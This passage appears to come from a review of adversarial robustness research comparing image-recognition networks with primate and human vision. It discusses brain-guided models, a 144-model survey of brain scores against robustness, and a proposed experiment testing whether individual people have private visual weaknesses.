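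The guidance came from models of the brain, and McNeal and colleagues found such models highly vulnerable to small changes in an image. The networks may therefore have benefited from a general property of the predicted responses, such as which photographs produce similar responses, without acquiring the brain's way of resisting small changes.

A survey of existing networks found a much weaker connection. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 144 models on 105 tests of similarity to brain recordings, similarity to human behaviour and performance on engineering tasks. They attacked the models with budgets of up to one level out of 255. The average brain score explained 9% of the variation in robustness at the smallest budget and 3% at the largest. The average behavioural score explained 6% at the smallest budget and essentially none at the largest.

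Some individual tests did better, particularly those that measure how a model handles texture. Models that could still recognise objects after the overall structure was broken up tended to be less robust. This fits the shape-based explanation, but with 105 tests, a few would look promising by chance.

The two studies are compatible because Shao and colleagues changed the guidance while keeping the network's design the same, whereas Hoak and colleagues compared models that differed in many ways. The recordings from monkeys also showed that a model can predict neurons' responses well but fail to control them, so a high average brain score is a poor guarantee of robustness. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven models whose first stage was designed to imitate the primary visual cortex, because that stage interfered with the gradients the attack needed. They suggest that earlier reports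 may have overestimated those models' robustness.

### Weaknesses that belong to one person

If human vision has hidden weaknesses of its own, as Kriegeskorte suggests, images made with a network would not reveal them, because such images can only exploit weaknesses that the viewer shares with the network. Averaging results across viewers would also hide any weakness specific to one person, since an image that reliably fooled one person in a hundred would look like a failed attack.

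Two results hint that some weaknesses are specific to one individual. Small image changes strongly affected single recording sites in Guo and colleagues' monkey, and the digits that Wei and colleagues made to get two particular people to disagree worked slightly better than digits made without models of individual people. But the monkey did not report what it saw, and the digits were visibly ambiguous, so neither result shows that a clear photograph can be made to fool one person and nobody else.

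A proper test would need a model of one person's vision, fitted to thousands of that person's answers and perhaps to brain recordings. The experimenter would attack the model and retrain it on the person's responses after each round, as Guo and colleagues did with neurons. Each round would need new photographs, because people remember pictures and may learn to spot the changes.

The experimenter would also need a second person with a model of their own, and would show both sets of images to both people. If the weaknesses were private, each person would respond more strongly to their own set. If people made the predicted choice 60% of the time with their own images and 52% with the other person's, each viewer would need about 600 trials per set to show the difference by the usual statistical standards. A gap of two points would require nearly 10,000 trials per set.

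If both people responded equally to both sets, they would share a weakness that standard networks had not revealed. If each responded mainly to their own set, people would resemble networks in having peculiar weaknesses, but would not have the same ones. If neither responded to either set, the result would be as hard to interpret as a failed attack on neurons, because the attack might only have exploited a flaw in the model.
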